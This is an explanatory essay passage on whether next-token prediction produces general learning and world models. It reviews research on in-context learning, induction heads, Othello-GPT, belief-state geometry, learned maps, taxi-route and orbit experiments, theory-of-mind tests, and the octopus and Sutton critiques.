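On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A large BERT model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. These scores are long out of date. They still matter for the argument because larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones did.

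Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised ones from pretraining. They expected the answer to vary by task, with translation clearly learned in pretraining and word puzzles more likely learned from the prompt.

### Why prediction rewards learning from the context

OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 to learn from examples in its prompt. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) had already offered an explanation of why it could. Training sequences come from many sources, without labels showing which source produced each one. To predict the rest of a sequence well, the network has to infer the source from the part it has seen.

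Coins give the simplest example. Suppose that each training sequence records flips of a different coin, and that the coins' chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After k heads in n flips, the best prediction is

P(heads next) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Before any flips, this gives 1/2. After 7 heads in 10 flips, it gives 8/12, or about 67%. The estimate is slightly less than the observed 70% because ten flips are limited evidence.

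Ordinary training leads to this rule. Of all the training sequences that begin with 7 heads in 10 flips, about two-thirds (8/12) continue with heads. The loss is lowest when predictions match frequencies, so training moves the network's prediction for the next flip towards 8/12. After training, the network can apply the rule to a coin it has never seen, updating its prediction after every flip without changing its weights.

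Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with only 20 units on 100,000 sequences of ten flips. Its internal states formed a grid much like the one the theory predicts, in which each state corresponds to the number of heads and tails so far. Heads followed by tails should therefore lead to the same state as tails followed by heads, since order doesn't change the formula's result, and in the trained network the two states were much the same.

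For sources of any kind, the best prediction is

P(next | past) = Σ P(source | past) × P(next | source, past)

where the sum covers all the sources. This is Bayesian inference: each source starts with a weight, called its prior probability, and gains weight when it would have predicted the past well. Solomonoff induction is the extreme case, with every computable predictor as a possible source.

As with Solomonoff's method, not knowing the source of a text adds little to the total loss. With 1,000 equally likely sources, the extra loss is at most about 10 bits, or 0.1 bits per token over 100 tokens. A good predictor of varied text can therefore adapt quickly to a new text, provided that the text resembles some of its training data.

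This result describes the best possible predictor, and a real network may fall short of it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which LSTMs and transformers reached the optimum on simple sources. They are not guaranteed to do so on sequences longer than those in training.

### From coins to prompts

A prompt with examples differs from an ordinary document. A biography might give a person's name, nationality and occupation, but it would not normally follow "Albert Einstein was German" with "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked why a model trained on ordinary documents would still complete the last sentence with "Polish".

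In their theory, each document has a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a biography, which governs how one token leads to the next. The examples in a prompt also share a concept. Each example provides evidence for that concept, but the unnatural jump to the next example adds misleading evidence. If the useful evidence outweighs the misleading evidence, the weight a perfect predictor gives to every wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and with enough examples it gives the best possible answer. Longer examples help because they provide more useful evidence per jump.

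Xie and colleagues tested the theory on about 10 million tokens of artificial text with five hidden concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as predicted. But reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, whereas the order of independent examples would not affect a perfect Bayesian predictor.

Another test involves what a predictor expects its own next prediction to be. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the Bayesian prediction is 8/12. Another head would raise it to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

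8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 8/12

so the average prediction doesn't change. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that real language models violate it. Bayesian inference is therefore best understood as the ideal that training rewards, and language models only approximate it.

### Induction heads

The Bayesian account does not explain how a transformer adapts to its context. The best-known mechanism is the induction head, described by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, from Anthropic. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in each layer. Suppose that a story mentions a place called "Vexley Harbour" and later mentions "Vexley" again, and treat each word as one token:

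1. In an early layer, one head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Harbour" now includes the information that "Vexley" came just before.
2. In a later layer, at the second "Vexley", the induction head searches for an earlier position that "Vexley" came before, and finds "Harbour".
3. The induction head copies "Harbour" forward, which makes it more probable as the next token.

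This procedure works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it is a general rule and not a memorised list of common phrases. Models need at least two layers to develop it.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training, at the same time as induction heads. An architectural change that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the ability appeared. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the ability. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only correlational.

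Later work suggests that induction heads do more than exact copying. According to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), they can combine evidence from longer and shorter matches, much like smoothing in older word-counting models. Copying can also depend on other components. In one small model tested in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head lowered the score on a copying task by 1.41, while removing the ordinary network block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

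Yin and Steinhardt (2025) challenged the claim that induction heads explain learning from examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, they compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task as a whole. Adding this output to a model's computation can make the model do the task without any examples.

The researchers removed heads of each type from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples, especially in larger models. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads remained. The earlier evidence used a different measure, the fall in loss over a long text, and induction heads usually mattered more on that measure. Many function-vector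 heads also began as induction heads during training, so the simple mechanism may be a step towards the more abstract one.

Gao and Gao traced the whole process for the "foo" and "bar" task in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. About twenty heads in the middle layers add each sentence's class, such as complaint or compliment, to the position of its label. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers attend to labels stored with the same class and copy them. In effect, these are induction heads that match meanings instead of exact tokens. About two dozen other heads suppress the most recent label, which the model would otherwise favour.

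The evidence is causal, because Gao and Gao moved internal values between nearly identical prompts and measured how the answer changed. It covers only sorting sentences into two classes, but it shows language models using a general lookup procedure learned from predicting text.

### Learning a function from examples

Other researchers have used problems where the best possible answer is known. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on sequences of input-output pairs. Each sequence used a different linear function, which multiplies 20 input numbers by 20 hidden weights and adds up the results. The transformer had to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs.

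The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of about 1. Least squares, the standard statistical method, finds the function exactly after 20 examples.

The transformer could not have done this just by storing the functions it was trained on. There were 32 million of them, but even the one closest to a new function would typically leave an error of about 0.2. A transformer trained on only 10,000 functions did about as well, although its closest match would leave an error of about 0.5. Other transformers learned more complicated rules in the same way, including small decision trees from 100 examples. Standard tree-learning methods did worse on these trees, but they had not been trained on millions of similar problems.

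Gradient descent, the method that trains the network itself, is one algorithm that a transformer might use here. For a linear function, start with weights of zero and take one step to reduce the squared error on the examples. The prediction for a new input x is then

prediction = η × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the examples' inputs and outputs, and η is the step size. For example, if 1 gives 2 and 2 gives 4, a step size of 0.2 produces a weight of 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2. The prediction for an input of 3 is then 6, which is correct.

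Attention can do this calculation because it compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier outputs, giving more weight to closer matches. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) gives weights with which one layer of attention without the softmax carries out exactly one step of gradient descent.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that transformers can implement gradient descent and ridge regression, a version of least squares that favours small weights. They then tested trained transformers. With noiseless data and inputs of eight numbers, a 16-layer transformer's predictions were much closer to those of least squares than to those of a single step of gradient descent. Transformers of other depths, or trained on noisy data, behaved more like other standard methods.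 So gradient descent is only one of the possible algorithms, and which one a transformer uses depends on the network and the data.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that these experiments provide little evidence about language models. The transformers were trained only on the kind of problem they were tested on, and never on text. The hand-built solutions also need some weight matrices with over 99.99% of their entries equal to zero, while those in LLaMA-7B, a real language model, are far less sparse.

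Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed with the order. Versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time do depend on order, but Shen and colleagues found that their sensitivity to order also differed from the model's. This is good evidence against the claim that language models generally learn from prompts by gradient descent. It doesn't contradict the more modest finding that sequence prediction can produce a working learning algorithm that nobody programmed.

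### What the training data must be like

In-context learning depends on the training data. Xie and colleagues found that it failed when all their artificial documents shared one concept, which left the model nothing to infer. It also failed when tokens followed one another at random, even though the model saw every possible pair. Models trained on five concepts could not learn five new ones from examples.

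Diversity probably explains why Garg and colleagues succeeded with new functions despite this last failure, since they trained on at least 10,000 functions. Raventós and colleagues studied the same kind of problem in 2023 while varying the number of training functions. With few functions, the transformer behaved as if no others could exist. Above a certain number, it learned new functions almost as well as the best general method. This departs from the Bayesian ideal, because a perfect predictor of the training data would use only the functions in that data.

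*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) mentions a similar experiment with images that used up to 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) tasks. The researchers created the tasks from a single set of handwritten digits by scrambling the images and labels.

In-context learning also depends on how the items in the training data are distributed. In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters. In-context learning emerged when the same characters recurred close together and when there were many rare ones. When a few characters were common and many were rare, the network could learn from the context and also remember the common ones. Text also contains many rare words, and they tend to recur close together. An unusual surname may appear twenty times in one article and almost nowhere else, so a model gains little from memorising it compared with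 learning it from the context.

A large, varied collection of text naturally contains these features of language, which helps explain why ordinary pretraining can produce an ability that researchers had to train for directly in the experiments above.

### How general is it?

A 2022 experiment by Min and colleagues seemed to show that models learn little from the examples in a prompt. When they replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, the accuracy of 12 models, including GPT-3, fell only slightly. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. For familiar tasks such as judging the tone of a review, examples apparently serve mostly to bring out what the model learned in pretraining.

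Larger models rely more on the labels in their prompts. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the prompts, so that positive reviews were marked negative. Small models largely ignored the reversal, while large models often followed the reversed labels, overriding what they had learned in pretraining. Large models were also better at using labels unrelated to the task, like "foo" and "bar". Gao and Gao found that smaller models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, can also use such labels, and that following reversed labels was associated with stronger suppression of the label words' ordinary meanings.

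Few-shot prompts may also contain too few examples to override what the model learned in pretraining. When context windows grew, Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, and reported in 2024 that performance kept improving on many tasks. The results resemble learning much more than recognizing familiar tasks, because with enough examples the model picked up reversed labels and numerical functions, and sometimes did about as well as with fine-tuning.

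In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, pursued generality more directly by training networks to predict the output of randomly generated computer programs, a practical step towards Solomonoff induction. Larger networks did better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. Text covers a much narrower range of patterns than programs can produce, so a model trained on text should in principle be less general, but better prepared for problems that people care about.

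A harder test is whether a model can learn a body of new knowledge from a document and apply it. *CL-bench* (2026) has 1,899 such tasks based on 500 long contexts. Experts wrote each context to include new information that its tasks require. *From Context to Skills* (2026) distinguishes this kind of learning from ordinary in-context learning, where a model picks up a simple pattern, and from long-context tests that mainly require finding a passage.

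When *CL-bench* appeared in February 2026, the best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025 and stronger models have appeared since, so this is weak evidence of a lasting limit. The tasks also test thoroughness, since each has about 17 grading criteria. Still, a model that could learn arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" had trouble learning from the equivalent of a new manual. Pretraining produces a general learner in the sense that it works on many subjects and with arbitrary labels, but how well it learns depends on how complex the new material is.

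### Learning that lasts

The most obvious objection is that a model loses what it learned in context when the context ends. Someone who learns a procedure on Monday still knows it on Tuesday, while a model has to read the instructions again. Developers can save notes and put them in the next prompt, which is often enough. But the notes take up space in the context, and Wang, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) that a longer context does not ensure that the model will keep and reuse what matters.

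The alternative is to write new knowledge into the weights after release. Ordinary fine-tuning can do this but may damage what the model already knows. The problem gets worse when facts arrive one at a time, because each update changes the model that has to learn the next fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) offers a way to compare methods in this setting.

Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose which of its own layers to update when it reads new material. They rewarded choices that helped it answer questions about the material later. For long documents, they instead used a reward based on the model's own probabilities. The model learned and retained more this way than with prompting, summaries or successive rounds of fine-tuning.

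Developers round a model's weights to save memory, so many slightly different values round to the same stored number. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) uses this by changing each weight only within the range that leaves the rounded number unchanged. The released file stays the same, and the new knowledge goes into a separate file that users can remove. On a test of obscure facts, the updated model answered 78–88% of the questions that the original model could not. It could also combine facts that the new text stated only in separate sentences.

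These results weaken the objection by showing that a pretrained model can keep learning. The objection is still partly right, because lasting learning required another method in addition to in-context learning. The tests mostly involved facts and documents, while a person who spends a year in a job also acquires skills and judgement that are much harder to write down.

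## Does predicting text require a model of the world and of minds?

In-context learning shows that a network can work out what kind of text it is reading. Supporters of next-token prediction also claim that the best way to predict a text is to model whatever the text is about. Ilya Sutskever made this claim in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, saying that a network trained to predict the next word accurately in many different texts is learning "a world model" (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023).

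*Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?* quotes Sutskever's best-known example, a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that he is about to name the culprit. Sutskever argues that a reader has to reason about the clues, the characters and their intentions to predict that name well.

The argument combines three claims, which need separate evidence:

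1. Need: a predictor can do well on some tokens only by tracking facts that the text doesn't state.
2. Discovery: ordinary training produces a network that tracks those facts, and not one that relies on shortcuts.
3. Transfer: what the network has learned still works in situations unlike its training data.

### When prediction needs hidden facts

Suppose the novel has five plausible suspects. A model that can't choose between them gives each a probability of 1/5, so its loss on the murderer's name is about 2.3 bits. A model that gives the right suspect a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.15 bits. Solving the mystery therefore lowers the loss, but so do simpler methods. A model can guess the least suspicious character, whom crime writers often choose, or recall the murderer's name from a plot summary if the novel is famous.

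*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves an exact version of the claim that prediction requires a world model, for simple worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, like a board game. If, after every legal sequence, a model gives a positive probability to every legal next token and to no others, then it can generate all the legal sequences and no others, and in that sense it has recovered the rules.

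A model can predict the next token almost perfectly without representing the world that the text describes. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A high score on next-token prediction therefore doesn't by itself show that a model tracks the board, so researchers have to look inside the network or find harder tests.

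### The board inside Othello-GPT

The most influential evidence for discovery comes from the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of the player's own. A disc can change colour many times, and the legal moves depend on the current colours.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received only lists of squares, such as A4 and H6, and no information about the board or the rules. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of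 the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal values. The best probe was wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network. A probe can't show whether the network uses this information, so they also changed the internal values until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match.

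After the edit, the network's predictions closely matched the legal moves on the edited board. They contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with 2.68 if the network had ignored the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce. This is also some evidence for transfer, since the network had never received a game leading to such a board.

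Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model stored the board more simply than Li and colleagues had thought. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the model's activations, were about 75% accurate at telling black discs from white, but 99.6% accurate at telling the current player's discs from the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues could then change a disc's colour in the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector at each layer.

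From about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network can probably find them without working out the full board. It seems to have both a representation of the board and some rules of thumb.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the same result in seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. But Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and 20 million random games cover it far more evenly than people's writing covers the real world.

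### Beliefs about a hidden process

A predictor often can't see the state of the world directly and has to infer it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied what networks learn in this case. One of their examples is a process that repeats three steps forever: it produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who knows the rule still has to work out which step comes next. Before seeing any tokens, the observer should give each step a probability of 1/3, and then update:

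| Tokens seen | Next step is the fixed 0 | Next step is the fixed 1 | Next step is the random bit | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three probabilities in the middle of each row are the observer's belief state. The first and last rows give the same prediction for the next token, but after seeing 0, 1 the observer also knows that the token after next will be a 0. A network trained on the next token could in principle discard this difference, but the theory of optimal prediction suggests that the network should keep it because later predictions depend on it.

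Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two other processes. In one, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's last layer reproduced this fractal. The map also worked when they fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, and the fractal disappeared when they paired the numbers with the wrong belief states.

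The other process produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no relation), but matched differences in the next-token predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31. So these networks stored information about the future beyond the next token, although their training didn't directly require it. The processes had only a handful of hidden states, and nobody knows how to write down the corresponding belief states for English.

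### Maps of space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a world model in networks trained on ordinary text. They gave Llama 2 base models tens of thousands of inputs, which were the names of places, people and artworks, as well as news headlines. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of each place, and a date for each of the other items, from the network's internal values at the end of the input.

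These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters. The ranking error is the share of other items that the probe placed closer to the correct point than the item itself, and guessing gives 0.5:

| Items | R² | Ranking error | Ranking error with the whole area or period left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
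| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| News headlines | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The last column shows the results when Gurnee and Tegmark left an entire country, state or decade out of the probe's training data. They ran this test because a model might store only which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn where each country lies from its labelled examples. The results for dates hardly changed. The results for places got worse but were still better than guessing. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates.

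This is good evidence that models learn the rough layout of the world from text alone, and larger models had more accurate maps. It is weaker evidence for a full world model, because a map doesn't predict what happens next, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, and the map of New York was poor.

### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

A network can also contain a map and still fail to navigate correctly. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections. One set of trips followed the shortest routes, another the shortest routes under varied conditions, and a third random routes. All the models chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips.

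To test whether the models had a coherent map, the researchers took pairs of partial routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. Both routes then have the same legal continuations, so a model with the right map should accept the same continuations after each. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the models scored between 0.05 and 0.50. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

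The problem appeared in practice when trips included detours. Replacing 1% of turns with random legal ones cut the shortest-route model's share of valid trips from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk model still completed 97% of trips validly when half the turns were replaced.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the taxi's position inside the network, moving it to another intersection, one move from its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model usually chose the right move from the new position. The model also had an internal record of the direction to the destination, which they call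 a goal compass.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model fails because it loses track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, so a weak signal for the true position can activate the pattern for a wrong one. This happens mostly on unfamiliar trips. The shortest route for a test trip was typically 32 moves, while training trips began about 9 moves from their destination. When the researchers continually strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

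The defence doesn't apply to the models trained on shortest routes or on a varied version of them, from which the researchers could reliably read only 13% and 17% of intersections. The original criticism therefore seems right about these models, though they also had less training data. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello model trained on random games passed their tests, while one trained on a much smaller set of championship games failed.

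A network's depth and training objective also affect its performance. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that a deeper network did substantially better on the taxi task. The paper also added a second objective, predicting the network's own next internal state. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two such deep networks, this objective raised the accuracy of a test for connections between intersections from 82% to 95%, but raised success on detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

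The taxi results are evidence that good prediction does not guarantee discovery. They suggest that discovery depends on data that reach the same situation in many ways. Human writing is purposeful, like a shortest route, but it also describes the same facts from many angles. Neither kind of taxi data therefore matches it closely.

### Orbits without gravity

Physics offers a stricter test of transfer, because a single law should apply to many problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

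F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

A model that had learned Newton's law should need few examples to predict the forces, but this one predicted them badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that described its predictions, they got a different nonsensical one for each sample of solar systems, such as the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

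Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to tokenization. The 2025 model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random starting vector, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins were close together, and it learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the inputs so that the network would learn to handle its own errors.

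Their networks predicted orbits well. Those that received 100 earlier positions learned Kepler's older description of orbits as ellipses, but didn't learn Newton's law precisely. Probes recovered the shape of each ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the forces with an R² of about 0.9. When the researchers cut the context to two positions, the probes recovered the forces better than the ellipses, and the R² for the forces rose to 0.999.

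The networks with the longer context also made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. They could predict well without learning about gravity, and the network learned Newton's law only after people who knew the physics had restricted its inputs. This limits the claim that prediction requires a model of the world. Training favors whatever hidden facts help predict the data at hand, which may not be the ones a scientist would want. Learning what orbits, falling apples and tides have in common would be more useful for predicting a corpus that contained all three, but these experiments didn't test whether a network would learn it.

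### Modelling the writer

Much of what determines the next word is in the writer's mind. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model trained on text by many people has to infer what each writer believes and wants. The sentiment neuron, which tracks whether a customer is pleased, is a simple example.

Andreas also built a toy corpus with three kinds of author. Two kinds each held a consistent set of beliefs, but the two sets contradicted each other. The third kind mixed the two sets. Nothing in the text named the author, but a network trained to predict it learned to continue a document with the beliefs shown in its opening. Inferring the author this way is the same as inferring the coin in the previous section. Andreas did not claim that real language models make this inference reliably.

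*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer using the name janus, distinguishes a base model, which it compares to the laws of physics, from the characters that appear in the model's text. The same model can continue an astronomer's lecture and a flat-earther's blog post, and a false statement in the blog post is little evidence of which facts the model has learned. This makes world models harder to test, because a wrong answer may be an accurate prediction of what a mistaken writer would say.

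Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that training a model to predict human writing does not limit it to the abilities of the writers, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose someone picks a word, computes its cryptographic hash (a scrambled code that is infeasible to reverse) and writes the hash followed by the word. This takes no special skill, but predicting the word requires reversing the hash. Similarly, a scientist can run an experiment and write down the result, while the predictor has to work out the result in advance.

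Shai and colleagues cite mathematical work showing that predicting a process can take a far more complicated machine than generating it. For example, a process that repeatedly outputs 0, 1 and then a random bit has three states, but an observer who doesn't know where it started needs more than three belief states to follow it.

In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models at predicting the next token of web text. People did consistently worse than even fairly small versions of GPT-3, so human ability is clearly not the upper limit for this task. But those small models were much worse than people at nearly everything else, so a predictor can beat people through its knowledge of common phrases without understanding more than they do. Yudkowsky's argument supports the claim that predicting text requires a model of the world and of minds, because it shows how much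 there is to learn from text, but it doesn't show that a predictor will learn it in training.

Sutskever made a related argument about transfer in a 2023 interview with Patel. He suggested that a capable enough network, if asked what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, might extrapolate to the behaviour of someone better than anyone in its data. This is possible in principle, but it requires the kind of generalisation that the taxi and orbit experiments cast doubt on.

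### Tests of theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, know and want. Psychologists usually test it with false beliefs. For example, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what someone who reads the label but can't see inside thinks the bag contains.

Michal Kosinski gave 40 tasks of this kind to several language models. To pass a task, a model had to correctly answer 16 questions about eight versions of the story, including versions in which the person's belief was true. In results published in 2024, GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, and the early models passed none.

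Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that such abilities could be fragile. In one altered story, the bag was transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed the bag contained chocolate. Other small changes, such as a trusted friend telling the person what was in the bag, had similar effects. The model had apparently learned how such stories usually go and did not consistently work out what the person could see.

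Later tests gave mixed results. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 was at least as good as people at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did worse at recognising when someone had accidentally said something hurtful. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could often infer what the speaker knew but tended not to commit to an answer.

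The same year, a test called *SimpleToM* measured separately whether a model could tell what a person believes and whether it could use that to predict what the person would do. In one story, a customer picks up a packet of crisps that has mould inside. GPT-4o nearly always recognised that the customer didn't know about the mould, but it correctly predicted what the customer would do next only about half the time. The taxi model was similar, in that it had a map but couldn't always use it.

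Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu and colleagues used linear probes on models' internal values to read whether a character in a story held a true or false belief. Changing the corresponding values changed the models' answers, much as editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed its moves.

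These models are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 perform. The older results still show that a good score on the standard stories is weak evidence that the ability transfers to new cases, because those stories and their answers are common in training text. Most of the models had also been post-trained, so the ability may not come from predicting text alone.

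### The octopus argument

Some critics think that no amount of success on such tests would be enough, because text lacks something essential to meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on words has no access to that relation.

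In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of the speakers.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then the other speaker invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how it went. The octopus can reply with praise, but it can't build the device or judge whether it would work. Finally, a bear attacks the speaker, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't give useful advice.

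This argument is mainly against discovery, and the bear is a test of transfer. The bear example has turned out to be a poor prediction about language models, which now give sensible advice about improvised weapons. One reason is that a language model was trained on millions of documents that mention bears, sticks and levers, while the octopus has only two people's conversations. Bender and Koller could answer that these documents are still only words.

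In the example of the world maps, Llama 2 had learned from text alone how places are arranged relative to one another, and the probe mostly had to learn how to convert this arrangement into coordinates. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick similarly found in 2022 that large language models could learn from a few examples to connect words such as "left" and "north" with positions on a simple grid. A better reply to the philosophical claim is therefore that text apparently supplies much of the structure, and a small amount of contact with the world can connect it to real things. The claim still holds in a narrower form, which is that without any such contact, nothing determines which real things the words refer to.

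### Predicting people and predicting events

Richard Sutton raised a more practical objection in 2025, when he told Patel that a world model should predict what will happen, while a language model predicts what a person would say. In his view, the language model imitates people who have a world model but does not have one itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus welcomed the interview in *Game over for pure LLMs* and agreed about the limits of pure prediction, though he puts more weight on built-in structure than Sutton does.

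The distinction is clearest where people are wrong. If most writers believe that a certain herb cures colds, the best prediction is that they will write that it does, even if the herb has no effect.

However, text also records what happened. A weather station's log gives the temperature each hour, so predicting the next entry means predicting the weather. Lab notebooks report measurements, and transcripts of computer sessions show commands followed by their output. To predict that output, a model has to work out what the program does. Bender and Koller accept a version of this point for programming languages, granting that tests that pair code with its results would give a learner some access to meaning. When such records are accurate, predicting what a person would write means predicting what happened.

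This reply answers the strongest form of Sutton's claim, that predicting text is never predicting the world, but it is weaker when the model must predict the consequences of actions. Hospital records may show that patients who receive a powerful drug die more often, because doctors give it to the sickest. A model that learned only this pattern would wrongly predict that withholding the drug saves lives. Reports of controlled experiments can correct the error, but only where someone has run the experiment and written it up.

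Sutton also argues that a model can't be surprised in any useful sense, because unexpected events don't change it. Patel replies that models do adjust within a context, for example by trying another approach after making a mistake in a math problem. Sutton considers mathematics a special case because its consequences can be calculated, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

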